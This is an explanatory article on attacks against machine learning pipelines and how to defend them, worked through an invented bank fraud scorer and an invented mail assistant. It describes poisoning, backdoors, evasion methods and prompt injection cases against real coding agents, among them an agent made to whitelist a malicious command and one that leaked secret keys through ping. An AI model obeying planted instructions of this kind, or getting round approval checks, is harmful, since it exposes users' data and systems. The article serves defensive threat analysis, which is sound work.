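# Securing whole machine learning pipelines, and when detecting attacks is better than preventing them

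## What is a machine learning pipeline, and how is it attacked?

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. A machine learning pipeline is the whole process, from collecting raw data to acting on a model's outputs, including the monitoring and retraining that follow. People or sensors supply the data, and people or other programs label it. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its outputs fit the examples. The finished model handles new inputs, for example by giving a payment a fraud score, labelling a photograph or answering a question, and a person or another system acts on the output.

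Researchers call the study of attacks on such systems adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the closest thing the field has to a standard vocabulary. It sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by what the attacker wants, can do and knows. It treats predictive systems, which classify or score, separately from generative ones, which produce text or images.

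Two invented systems, one of each kind, will serve as examples. The first belongs to a bank and scores 1,000,000 card payments a day. It retrains every night on past payments and customers' fraud reports. It uses a ready-made model from an outside vendor to turn merchant names and descriptions into numbers. A fixed rule then approves or holds each payment according to its score. The second system is an assistant built on a large language model, which is a model trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. The assistant reads its user's incoming mail and can send mail, delete mail and make payments.

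### From raw data to action

*SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), an early survey of the field, describes a running machine learning system in four steps. The system collects input features, processes them, feeds them to the model, and passes the output to a person or program that acts on it. In a network intrusion detector, for example, the inputs are network events and the action may be to block an address. An attacker can interfere at each step, and training the model involves a separate series of steps that gives attackers more opportunities.

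Later accounts divide the pipeline into more steps. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) lists 19, from defining the problem to retiring the system, with separate steps for labelling, security testing and rollback. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) lists 32 stages in four layers (data, model, distribution and application). It links the last layer back to the first because hostile feedback from users can end up in the next round of training data. At the bank, user feedback enters the training data every night.

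For security, the number of stages matters less than who controls each one.

| Stage | At the bank | For the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Cardholders and merchants generate the records, fraudsters among them | The model's developer gathers text, much of it from websites that anyone can write |
| Labelling | Customers, through their fraud reports | People whom the developer hires to rate answers |
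| Outside components | The vendor of the merchant model | The developer, who supplies the whole language model |
| Training | The bank's data team | The developer |
| Input in daily use | Whoever holds a card number | Anyone who knows the user's address |
| Decision and action | The bank, through its approve-or-hold rule | The assistant's maker, through the tools it connects and the checks it adds |
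| Monitoring and retraining | The bank's staff and a nightly job | The maker and the developer |

Outsiders control several of the items in these rows in both systems. A trust boundary is the point where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats the life-cycle stages as security boundaries.

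A person's place in the chain also limits which attacks they can carry out. Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of attackers who cooperate, that whoever owns or provides the data cannot access the settings of the training run. A model provider can build a flaw into the architecture, but must leave the model's capacity unchanged to avoid detection. A client of the finished system can only send it inputs.

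### The attacks, stage by stage

The first attack in the chain is poisoning, in which the attacker changes training data or a model component so that the trained model misbehaves. At the bank, a fraud ring could make many small payments in a set pattern from accounts it controls and report none of them, so that the nightly retraining teaches the model to treat the pattern as harmless. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance from targeted poisoning, which changes its output on a few chosen inputs.

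The best-known real cases involve systems that kept learning after release. In 2016, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after Twitter users poisoned it in less than 24 hours. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to train Gmail's spam filter to let their later mail through. Papernot and colleagues describe the mechanism in its simplest form, an attack by Kloft and colleagues on a detector that flags any input too far from the average of recent data. The attacker feeds in points just inside the limit on one side, which shifts both the average and the limit in that direction.

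It is debatable how serious a threat poisoning is to card fraud detection. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) considers it minor, since even many fraudsters working in parallel could hardly inject enough payments to affect training. This is plausible for attacks on the whole model, because a ring would have to make 10,000 payments a day to supply 1 per cent of the example bank's records. But Vassilev and colleagues describe poisoning aimed at one subpopulation, which takes only a small number of records, though more for larger groups. One online shop's customers could be such a group. Fraudsters who hold accounts at the bank can also file false fraud reports, which gives them some control over the labels.

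A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains the attacker's trigger. In the first published example, BadNets (2017), Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a chosen class, so the trained classifier put any image with the patch into that class. The bank is most exposed through the outside component, which a dishonest vendor could build so that a certain string in a merchant's name always makes a payment look safe. An attacker who plants a backdoor through the data needs access to both the training set and the input that carries the trigger. A supplier of the model or its code can plant one without access to the bank's data.

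Evasion happens in daily use and leaves the model as it is. The attacker changes an input so that the finished model gets it wrong, as when a thief with a stolen card number adjusts the amount and the hour of a purchase until the fraud score falls below the bank's threshold. A standard way to compute such changes is the fast gradient sign method:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and J the model's error. The gradient ∇ₓ J gives the direction in which changing each feature increases the error, and the method moves every feature by the same small step ε in that direction. Papernot and colleagues report that a model close to the best of its day misclassified 89.4 per cent of the inputs made this way from a standard set of handwritten digits. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) applies the method to card payments. It first attacks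 a model that has gradients, then tries the payments that evaded that model on a second model that has no gradients.

Attackers in the field often use crude methods. Vassilev and colleagues report a study of a commercial phishing page detector, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the image classifier had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimisation.

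In model extraction, the attacker copies a model by collecting its answers to many queries. A gang could make test purchases with cards it controls, note which purchases the bank holds, and train its own imitation of the scorer. An exact copy is unattainable, and a functionally equivalent one generally takes too much computation, but a rough imitation is enough for practicing evasion. Duddu and colleagues add that an attacker searching for one evasive input usually discards the other queries and answers, which someone building a copy would want to buy.

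Attackers can also use queries to extract information about training data. One method is membership inference, which determines whether a given record was in the training set. Training lowers a model's error on the records it uses, so in a simple version the attacker measures the model's error on the record and guesses "yes" if it is below a fixed threshold. An outsider with access to the bank's scores could learn that a certain person's payments were in its training data. Language models can also reproduce training text outright, so someone who gives the mail assistant's model the opening words of a private document may get the text that follows.

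Prompt injection is possible only where a language model reads material that others have written. The attacker hides instructions in that material, and the model follows them against its user's interest. For example, a stranger could email the mail assistant an order to forward the user's invoices to an outside address, and the attack would succeed if the assistant obeyed. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the attack works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. They call this form indirect prompt injection to distinguish it from cases where the user is the attacker. Researchers have demonstrated mail clients that forward private messages when given such instructions, and an injected email can also instruct the model to send copies of that email to the user's contacts.

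### What the attacker knows

The same attack can be easy or hard depending on what the attacker knows. *FRAUDability* (2023), a paper on attacks against fraud detectors, divides this knowledge into four parts: the training data, the set of features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four. A black-box attacker sees only the system's outputs, which may be a score or just "approved" or "held". A gray-box attacker falls in between, like the one in *FRAUDability*, who knows the features and the algorithm and estimates the parameters by gathering substitute data and training a stand-in detector on it.

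Attackers with only black-box access can still evade a classifier, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to do so, according to Vassilev and colleagues. But fraudsters face obstacles that attackers on image classifiers do not. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025) notes that they cannot change a card's fixed features, and that the bank also scores each payment on aggregated features, such as a summary of how the card has been used, which a thief who has just obtained the card number knows little about.

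An attacker's knowledge of a defence matters most when someone claims that the defence works. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines this strictly. The attacker starts once the defence is completely specified, and only the threat model (the stated assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can do) limits what they may try. If the defender then changes something, the attacker can adapt the attack again. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls resistance to non-adaptive attacks necessary but not sufficient, since existing attacks were tuned on existing defences and may fail on a new one for trivial reasons.

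A bad adaptive attack can also mislead. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examines a defence whose inventors tried an adaptive attack and got nearly the same result as with an attack that ignored the defence. The paper treats this as a warning sign that the adaptive attack may be bad, because knowing the defence should almost always help an attacker. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which studies Google's Gemini models, finds that many academic evaluations of prompt injection defences still don't use adaptive attacks.

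### Robust accuracy

The standard way to measure evasion starts with an evaluator fixing how far the attacker may change an input, usually by limiting the distance between the original input x and the altered input x′. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) writes this limit as d(x′, x) ≤ ε. A common choice for d is the L∞ distance, which is the largest change in any single feature. If ε is 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the attacker may shift every pixel of an image at once, each by up to 8 steps.

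Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the worst change allowed within that limit. An input counts only if the model f gives the right label y for every permitted x′:

robust accuracy(ε) = share of test inputs (x, y) with f(x′) = y for all x′ such that d(x′, x) ≤ ε

At ε = 0 this is ordinary accuracy. It can only stay level or fall as ε grows, so a figure means very little unless its ε is given.

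Nobody can try every x′ for a model of any significant size, so evaluators run attacks and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly, which gives an upper bound on the true value. Suppose a model classifies all of 100 test images correctly, but one attack fools it on 30 of them and a second attack fools it on a different 30. Reporting either attack alone gives 70 per cent. A real attacker would use whichever attack works on each image, which leaves 40 per cent. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends this second method, which counts an image as correct only if every attack on it fails.

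The distance limit comes from image research, where the point at which people notice a change is a natural boundary. It suits the bank poorly. *FRAUD-RLA* argues that fraudsters don't need to be imperceptible, because human investigators only look at the payments most likely to be fraud. A thief is limited by which fields of a payment they can alter and whether the altered purchase is still worth making. So high robust accuracy for small changes to every field would be little evidence of how well the bank's model handles a thief who makes one large change to the amount.

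### Before, during and after

Defenses against these attacks differ in when they act. Prevention acts before an attack takes effect, so the attack fails even if nobody notices it. The bank might train its scorer on frauds with altered amounts and hours, so that such changes no longer lower the score. The assistant's maker might block any component that reads strangers' mail from using the payment tool. Such preventive measures have limits.

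Detection works after an attack has started but before it has done all its harm. A detector reports or rejects a suspected attack, such as a run of tiny test purchases on one card, and limits the harm only through the response that follows. Responses include blocking the attack, rolling back or repairing the affected system, and tracing the source. For example, the bank can hold the card's next payment. If it finds that last night's training data were poisoned, it can restore the previous night's model and look for the records responsible. Vassilev and colleagues describe a technique for this search called poison forensics, which traces an attack on a deployed model back to the malicious training samples.

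Some measures are hard to place in this order. Poisoning that degrades a whole model usually shows up in its ordinary performance figures, but Vassilev and colleagues consider discovery during testing or deployment less desirable. They classify filters that remove suspicious records before training as prevention. That label fits the filters' timing, but they work by flagging records, and they will miss some poisoned ones and discard some clean ones, so they belong with the detectors.

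The time available to respond also varies greatly between actions. A bank can hold a payment while it phones the customer, but the assistant's maker has no similar chance to check an email before it goes out unless it builds in a delay.

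## Why is securing the model alone not enough?

Robust accuracy measures a model by itself. A bank whose fraud scorer has high robust accuracy could still lose money through attacks on the merchant model that feeds the scorer, or on the rule that acts on the score. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues argue in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) that such gaps are common. They had full access to deployed machine learning systems with millions of users, and concluded that defences built into models had not substantially improved security in practice because real deployments often violate the defences' assumptions.

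### What attackers are free to do

Many of those assumptions concern what an attacker can change. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that well over fifty papers on defences against altered inputs assume an attacker can change a given input only within a fixed limit, the same assumption used to measure robust accuracy. Many of these papers justify the limit by saying that the change must escape human notice. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need a change that nobody could see, and found no compelling example.

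The attackers they found work under different limits. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep it watchable, but can crop the picture or film it off a television screen, because the viewers want the stream to evade detection. A malware author has to keep the program working but can change everything else. Spammers who send their advertisements as images create them from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to.

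The usual example of an attack on a model is a stop sign altered slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over is easier, needs no knowledge of machine learning and already happens. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway, since signs blow down and some junctions never had one, and the control system around the classifier has to provide that protection. A classifier that resisted tiny changes but did worse on ordinary signs would not obviously be an improvement.

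Others can check the survey of papers, but the failure to find an example is weaker evidence because one could still turn up. Evtimov and colleagues report that their experience with a deployed system agrees with it, and the crude phishing pages that Vassilev and colleagues describe also fit. Seven years after the survey, in the 2025 talk *Meta concerns in ML security/privacy*, Asokan still rated the field's models of the attacker as "needs work".

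### Faults between the components

When Evtimov and colleagues developed attacks, they often found the vulnerability in ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. Making each model more accurate would not have fixed it. Suppose the example bank's programmers add an exception to the approve-or-hold rule, so that a payment slightly above the threshold still passes if the merchant's description resembles a supermarket's. A fraudster can then get those payments through by registering a shop with a similar description, even though both models work as designed.

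Models also often act on the outputs of other models. If the first one fails to stop an invalid input, the later ones receive data outside the range they can handle. Evtimov and colleagues write that a hostile input of this kind leads to a full compromise of the system. An input that is only unusual makes the later models and code behave in undefined ways, which reveals information that helps an attacker find a more effective input. At the bank, a merchant name made of random symbols could make the scorer behave this way.

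The team found that the natural remedy, checking inputs before they reach any model, was less robust and more improvised than the models themselves. Many applications have no exact definition of a valid input. Even where the rule is clear, as with a voice command system that should reject recordings, there is less training data. The benchmark for detecting fake recordings held 18,000 utterances, while a dataset for transcription held more than 65,000. A model trained to reject invalid inputs may also be vulnerable to the same kinds of attack as the model it protects.

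Faults also took a long time to repair. Code that handles a model's outputs is written for a certain distribution of those outputs. If the bank's redesigned scorer gave higher scores overall, a rule that holds every payment scoring above 0.9 would hold far more payments. In systems that processed stored outputs, engineers had to run old models alongside new ones until the new ones had produced enough data, so known vulnerabilities often remained for long periods. Evtimov and colleagues found it more practical to leave the model unchanged and surround it with separate defence algorithms that engineers can update quickly when a new attack appears.

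All of these findings rest on the team's experience. The paper doesn't name the product or count the flaws, and its most precise measure of how frequently they occur is "often". It is good evidence that such faults occur in large systems run by competent engineers, but it can't reliably show how common they are elsewhere.

### Raising the cost of an attack

Much of Evtimov and colleagues' advice is based on their observation that attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even when they knew every software component and the model's architecture, parameters and configuration. The team therefore recommends that a system stop feeding inputs to its models, and stop revealing their answers, once it has received several "wrong" inputs.

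The reasoning comes from the work factor, the effort and resources an attacker needs to succeed. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) advises designers to compare the work factor with the attacker's resources. Its example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. That may be adequate against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million passwords a second can test them all in under half a second.

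Evtimov and colleagues want a small effort by the defender to force a disproportionately large one on the attacker, and they apply this idea to how a system gets its inputs. An attacker who can send pixels directly to a cloud vision service only has to replace the image. If the images come from a camera, the attacker has to either project a fake object, which takes careful set-up or expensive equipment, or make a physical patch, which takes knowledge of the model's internals. Objects that fool depth sensors are even harder to make and more conspicuous. The team also noticed that a physical attack on video worked in some frames and failed in others, and they suggest treating such inconsistency as a possible sign of an attack.

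Suppose, for illustration, that a gang needs 1,000 test purchases to find one that evades detection. The bank holds half of them and blocks a card after its fifth held payment. With this lockout, the gang needs 500 / 5 = 100 cards. Whether that deters anyone depends on the price of stolen cards and the value of the evasive purchase.

Saltzer and Schroeder thought their own principle applies "only imperfectly to computer systems", because systematic trial cannot defeat many protection mechanisms. Attackers get round those by waiting for a hardware failure or searching for a programming error, and it is very hard to estimate how long that takes. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, a later commentary, describes how teams of testers in the early 1970s systematically found flaws that let them break in. The same problem applies to a machine learning pipeline. An attack by repeated queries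 resembles password guessing, so the bank can estimate how much effort it takes. It can't do that for a mistake in its approve-or-hold rule, which a lucky fraudster might find on the first day.

### Ten older principles

Saltzer and Schroeder gave eight principles for protection mechanisms, plus two, including the work factor, that they considered imperfect fits. Papernot (2018) applied all ten to machine learning in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*.

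| Principle | What it asks for | An application from Papernot |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | A small, simple design | Careful training on hostile inputs can beat many elaborate defences |
| Fail-safe defaults | No access unless a rule permits it | Withhold predictions made with low confidence |
| Complete mediation | A check on every access | Control access to the model and verify the integrity of its data |
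| Open design | No reliance on a secret design | Attackers can copy a hidden model and practise on the copy |
| Separation of privilege | Two keys where one would do | Combine models trained on independent data pipelines |
| Least privilege | Only the powers a job needs | Cut off access to the training data once training ends |
| Least common mechanism | As little shared machinery as possible | Send untrusted queries to a more robust, slower model |
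| Psychological acceptability | Protection that people use correctly | Explain why a model refuses an input |
| Work factor | Attack costs that exceed the attacker's means | Puzzles that defeat machines are little use if human solvers are cheap |
| Compromise recording | Reliable evidence of a break-in | Trace a prediction to the training records behind it |

Most of these measures lie partly or wholly outside the model. Papernot adds that a model can only be as secure as the computer that hosts it, since a leak from the processor can expose the data that the model analyses. The host's security can also depend on the model. If a network's control software relies on a model to spot intruders, fooling that model may bring down the whole network.

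People disagree about open design in practice. Evtimov and colleagues found that designers of machine learning systems preferred to keep the details hidden, and conceded that the designers had a reason, since publishing a model's parameters makes strictly stronger attacks possible. Papernot thinks secrecy gains little, because an insider may leak the model and outsiders can build a substitute from its answers. These positions are compatible if secrecy only delays attackers by raising the work factor for a while.

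Compromise recording is an early argument for detection. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can take the papers only by damaging the cabinet, so the owner will know they are gone and can respond, just as an army can draw up a new plan if it knows the old one has leaked. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that computer systems seldom used this approach because a clever attacker can erase the traces. Papernot considers it especially difficult in machine learning because people don't understand well how training data produce a given output.

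Defences can also work against each other. For example, an owner may watermark a model by training it to give wrong answers to a few chosen inputs, to recognise stolen copies. This is deliberate poisoning, so a later defence against poisoning may erase the watermark. Asokan notes that researchers usually test a defence only against the risk it addresses, though real deployments need several defences at once. Asokan also reports that a method for predicting conflicts between defences was right for 81 per cent of 30 combinations that earlier work had not explored.

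### When the trusted part is itself a model

The mail assistant is an agent, a language model that calls tools repeatedly to carry out a task. Because the model chooses the actions, the system around it is harder to secure.

Ordinary computer security relies on a trusted computing base, the part of a system that enforces the rules and that an attacker cannot influence. For example, hardware can mark a region of memory as data so that the processor never runs its contents as a program. This protection works the same way every time. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that in an agent, the language model itself becomes part of the trusted base, and its behaviour is probabilistic. The same request can produce different outputs, and training a model never to do something only makes that behaviour unlikely.

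They give the example of a model that correctly denies unauthorised access 99 per cent of the time. An attacker who can keep trying will exploit the rest. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is 63 per cent for 100 emails and 95 per cent for 300. A real attacker should do better than this, because they can search for wordings that work.

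Fixed rules around the model are hard to write, too. A phone app has a set purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, but the permissions an agent needs change with each request. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to comment on an entry in a software project's issue list and then to summarise it. The first task requires permission to write in one comment box, while the second requires only permission to read. The agent also can't ignore every instruction it finds in outside material, because it has to follow the instructions in a tool's documentation to use the tool.

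The same paper describes 11 attacks on real products and matches each to the security principles it violated. All 11 violated secure information flow, the rule that data must not pass between trusted and untrusted parts of a system without permission. Six also violated least privilege.

Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, had a settings file listing the commands it could run automatically, and it was able to edit that file. An attacker could use prompt injection to make Amp add a malicious command to the list, and the command would then run on the developer's machine. This design violated tamper resistance, the principle that nothing outside the trusted base can alter the base or its rules. Christodorescu and colleagues recommend preventing the agent from changing such files and requiring a person to approve any edit.

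Another attack exploited Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places. Anthropic had mistakenly exempted ping, a command that checks whether another computer responds. Before contacting a computer, ping looks up its name on the internet. Instructions hidden in a code file told the agent to read secret keys and run ping so that the lookup sent the keys to the attacker's server. This broke least privilege, since the agent had no constant need for a command that could contact any address. The proposed remedy is to restrict ping to trusted or approved addresses.

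These cases are documented, so they are stronger evidence than Evtimov and colleagues' general impressions. But they are a selection, and 10 of the 11 come from the published work of Johann Rehberger, who co-wrote the paper, so they can't show what share of all attacks a well-designed system would stop.

### The case for working on the model

All 11 attacks also began with a model acting on instructions that an attacker had planted, which is a reason to improve the model. If a model is easily fooled, the system built around it inherits its errors wherever the rules leave the model a choice. For example, if the mail assistant may pay invoices, a forged invoice with the wrong account number can pass every permission check. Christodorescu and colleagues accept that even a model that ignores every injected command has to reason with outside data, which can still lead it to call a tool with the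 wrong details.

Controls outside the model also make the system less useful. Erasing an agent's working memory between tasks is safe, but the agent loses what it has learned. An agent that fixes its plan before reading any outside material can't adapt the plan to what it finds. Asking users for approval leaves the decision to people who may lack the expertise and patience to make it. The loss isn't always large. Christodorescu and colleagues cite a system of tool permissions that cut the success rate of attacks from 41.2 to 2.2 per cent in benchmark tests while the agent stayed useful.

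Another argument for studying models in isolation is that researchers can check the results. For some neural networks, software can prove that no change to a given input within a stated limit will alter the answer. Christodorescu and colleagues consider agents substantially harder to verify, because they take in material from outside tools, feed it back into later decisions and communicate in ordinary language.

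Privacy research offers a guarantee that covers a whole training algorithm. Papernot gives the definition of differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the result:

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S]

Here M is the training algorithm, d and d′ are datasets that differ in one record, and S is any set of possible results. The ε in this formula measures privacy loss and is unrelated to the distance limit in robust accuracy. At ε = 0.1, including a particular customer's payment can make any outcome at most about 10.5 per cent more likely. The guarantee assumes nothing about the attacker's knowledge or methods, so it also holds against attacks not yet invented. Papernot notes that security against manipulation has no comparable formal definition.

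Gilmer and colleagues doubt that small changes matter much for security, but they still see value in studying them. In a passage that Boing Boing (2019) quotes, they argue that errors found by optimisation are still errors and worth removing if possible. They would present such work as a contribution to machine learning in general.

By Gilmer and colleagues' count, later work found 18 of these defences less robust than originally reported. Researchers could show this because the proposals made specific claims about specific models. But outsiders can't run the same kind of test on Evtimov and colleagues' finding that attackers seldom succeed at the first attempt, because the systems are private and the paper gives no rate to compare with.

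## How is a threat and hazard analysis of the whole pipeline done?

The owner of a machine learning system can look for its weak points before anyone attacks it. In a threat analysis, the owner starts from the attackers and works out what they want and how they could get it. A hazard analysis starts from the losses the owner wants to avoid and identifies decisions inside the system that could lead to them, whether or not anyone means harm. The example bank needs both because they find different faults. All of the bank's figures below are illustrative.

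### Drawing the system

*Security and Privacy*, a lecture from a Carnegie Mellon University course on building machine learning products, describes the usual steps of a threat analysis. Analysts first draw the system's components and connections and mark the trust boundaries. They then list the attacks that each untrusted connection allows and devise a defence against each attack.

McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) provide a starting diagram in *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*. Their generic system has nine components connected by information flows: raw data in the world, dataset assembly, datasets, learning algorithm, evaluation, inputs, model, inference algorithm and outputs. They show how Google's translation system fits and expect engineers to map their own systems the same way. The bank's scorer fits too, but none of the nine components is a decision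 rule or a person, so the bank has to add its approve-or-hold rule, the staff who take fraud reports, and the link from those reports back to training.

On the finished drawing, data cross a trust boundary in these places:

| Connection | Who controls the other end | What the bank takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Payment request to scorer | Whoever holds the card number, and the merchant | The merchant's name and description |
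| Fraud report to training labels | Account holders, and the staff who take their calls | That reported payments were fraud and the rest were not |
| Vendor to merchant model | The vendor and its own suppliers | That the new version behaves like the one the bank tested |
| Past payments to nightly training | Cardholders and merchants | That recent payments are a fair sample |
| Approval or refusal to cardholder | Anyone with a card | That the answer reveals little about the scorer |

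STRIDE is a common checklist for listing attacks. Its letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Applying it to the connection that carries fraud reports yields several attacks. A stranger could file a report in a customer's name, or a bribed employee could alter one. A customer could deny a purchase they made. A fraudster could learn from the bank's replies which payments it investigates. A ring could file thousands of false reports to delay the true ones, and a flaw in the online form could let an outsider edit other people's records. CMU warns that such lists get long, that many entries aren't critical, and that using STRIDE doesn't guarantee a complete list.

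### The bank's attackers

The same lecture describes an attacker by goal, knowledge, possible actions, resources and incentive. Four attackers matter most to the bank.

| Attacker | Goal | Knowledge | Actions | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside fraudster | Buy goods with stolen cards | Sees only approvals and refusals | Sends payments, which later become training data | Price of stolen cards |
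| Dishonest labeller | Make a ring's payments look harmless, for a share of the money | Knows which payments customers reported | Withholds, invents or alters fraud reports | Risk of discovery |
| Compromised supplier | Sell a way past the scorer | Knows the merchant model fully, but not the scorer | Alters the merchant model before delivery | The vendor's own security |
| Extortionist | Make the bank refuse genuine customers until it pays | Sees only approvals and refusals | Sends payments and false fraud reports | Number of accounts under its control |

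People who think about fraud usually picture it getting through, so the extortionist is easy to forget. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021), a survey written for engineers, separates attacks that get bad inputs past a system from attacks that cause so many false alarms that legitimate users can't use it.

They also rank what an attacker can do to data, from weakest to strongest: read it, inject new records, modify existing ones, or logically corrupt it. The bank can use this for a rough ranking before anyone estimates costs. The outside fraudster can only inject new records, while an employee who handles fraud reports can modify existing ones.

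*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems*, the study with the 19-step pipeline, has its own list of four attackers: an outsider who can only query the system, a collaborator with partial inside knowledge, an insider with access to everything, and a supply-chain attacker. The list sorts people by their access to software, so a customer who can only report which payments were fraud fits none of the four well, even though this bank uses those reports as training labels.

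### An attack tree and its prices

An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the top and splits it into the ways of reaching it. Sometimes the branches are alternatives, and the attacker needs only one. Sometimes they are steps, and the attacker has to complete them all. If each step has a price, the rest is arithmetic:

cost of a choice = the lowest cost among its alternatives

cost of a sequence = the sum of the costs of its steps

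In the bank example, the attacker's goal at the top of the tree is to get a series of large payments approved on stolen cards. The trial-and-error branch is based on the earlier lockout example, where the gang needed 100 cards to make 1,000 test purchases.

| Way to the goal | Steps, all of them necessary | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trial and error | 100 stolen cards at $20 ($2,000); labour ($1,000) | $3,000 |
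| Poisoned training | 40 accounts ($4,000); a month of small payments ($3,500); a shop to receive them ($500); no fraud reports ($0) | $8,000 |
| Exception in the approve-or-hold rule | An employee who reveals that supermarkets get easier treatment ($10,000); a shop with a similar description ($500) | $10,500 |
| Backdoor in the merchant model | A break-in at the vendor ($150,000); a shop whose name contains the trigger ($500) | $150,500 |

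The ring has two ways to achieve the step "no fraud reports." It could pay an employee $15,000 to lose the reports, but since it owns the accounts, it can simply not file any.

The cheapest attack, trial and error, costs $3,000. Suppose the bank now blocks a card after its first held payment instead of its fifth. The gang would then need 500 cards, and trial and error would cost $11,000. But a gang that compares prices would switch to poisoning, which still costs $8,000. The stricter rule therefore adds $8,000 to the cost of trial and error but only $5,000 to the cost of the cheapest attack.

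Every attack except trial and error requires a shop that the gang controls. If tighter checks on new merchants raised the price of a shop to $5,000, poisoning would cost $12,500, and trial and error would be the cheapest attack at $11,000. MITRE (2026) looked for such shared steps when it investigated OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. It mapped what attackers did, diagrammed the flow of the attacks, and identified the "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on.

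Ranking by cost alone leaves out how widely an attacker can spread the cost and how much the attack earns. If the vendor serves 50 banks, the break-in costs $3,000 per bank, which makes the branch at the bottom of the table nearly as cheap as the one at the top. Earnings differ too, since an evasive purchase found by trial and error works until the bank notices it, while a poisoned scorer could let a whole class of payments through for weeks. The bank should therefore also estimate the likely profit from each branch. The cost and profit estimates are both guesses, and an error of a factor of three would be enough to reorder the first three rows.

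### What catalogues of attacks add

A tree has only the branches that the people drawing it thought of. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs the main public source of further ideas, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the training company CyberDefenders, traces it to a 2020 matrix that MITRE built with Microsoft and others. ATLAS sorts attacks into tactics (what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given stage) and techniques (how). In the May 2026 edition, 14 of its 16 tactics come from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. The other two are specific to AI. One covers gaining access to the model, which ranges from sending it queries to holding its parameters, and the other covers preparing an attack on it.

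The guide recommends going through the tactics one at a time and asking what an attacker could do with the access your system gives. Case studies can help with this, such as one from 2020 in which Microsoft's security testers attacked an internal model that approved requests for cloud resources. They queried the model until they could build a working copy, found inputs that the copy mishandled, and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have denied.

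The bank's tree has no branch for practising on a copy. Suppose a copy cut the number of live test purchases from 1,000 to 200, including those needed to build it. The gang would then need only 100 cards even under the strict lockout, and the cheapest attack would cost $3,000 again. The bank's calculation would therefore be wrong because it left out the attack in one case study.

MITRE's *Updates* (2025) also added a "maturity" label to each ATLAS technique, which grades the evidence for it. The grade "feasible" means that someone has shown the technique to work in a research or academic setting. Users can now filter the catalogue by maturity, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026). Several large banks, including JPMorganChase and Lloyds, contributed to that round of work.

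A fraudster also has to turn purchases into money. MITRE covers this in a separate catalogue, the Fight Fraud Framework, published in April 2026. Help Net Security's *MITRE releases a shared fraud-cyber framework built from real attack data* lists its seven tactics, which run from reconnaissance to monetization. In *Fraud Fighters United with MITRE F3*, Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron (2026) justify the framework by pointing out that fraud analysts see one part of an attack and cyber defenders see another. In the poisoning branch, for example, the bank's fraud team would see the stolen cards and its data team would see the training job, and neither would have much reason to connect them.

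Unlike ATLAS, McGraw and colleagues' list doesn't require an attacker. Many of its 78 risks are design flaws that well-meaning engineers introduce, such as letting a model's outputs return to it as training data. Its ten most important risks include manipulation of systems that keep learning while in use, attacks through a ready-made base model, and direct tampering with outputs between the model and the world. The first two apply to the bank's nightly retraining and its merchant model. The third suggests a branch that the tree lacks, in which an intruder changes the score on its way to the approve-or-hold rule without having to fool any model.

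Counting threats is less useful than it looks. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* counts 93, of which 26 come from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database (a public record of AI failures and misuse) and 55 from research papers. For the papers, the researchers randomly sampled 300 of the 4,820 articles their search returned and had AI agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o extract attack methods, weaknesses and life-cycle stages. The study calls all 93 scenarios "real-world", although 59 per cent come from the literature.

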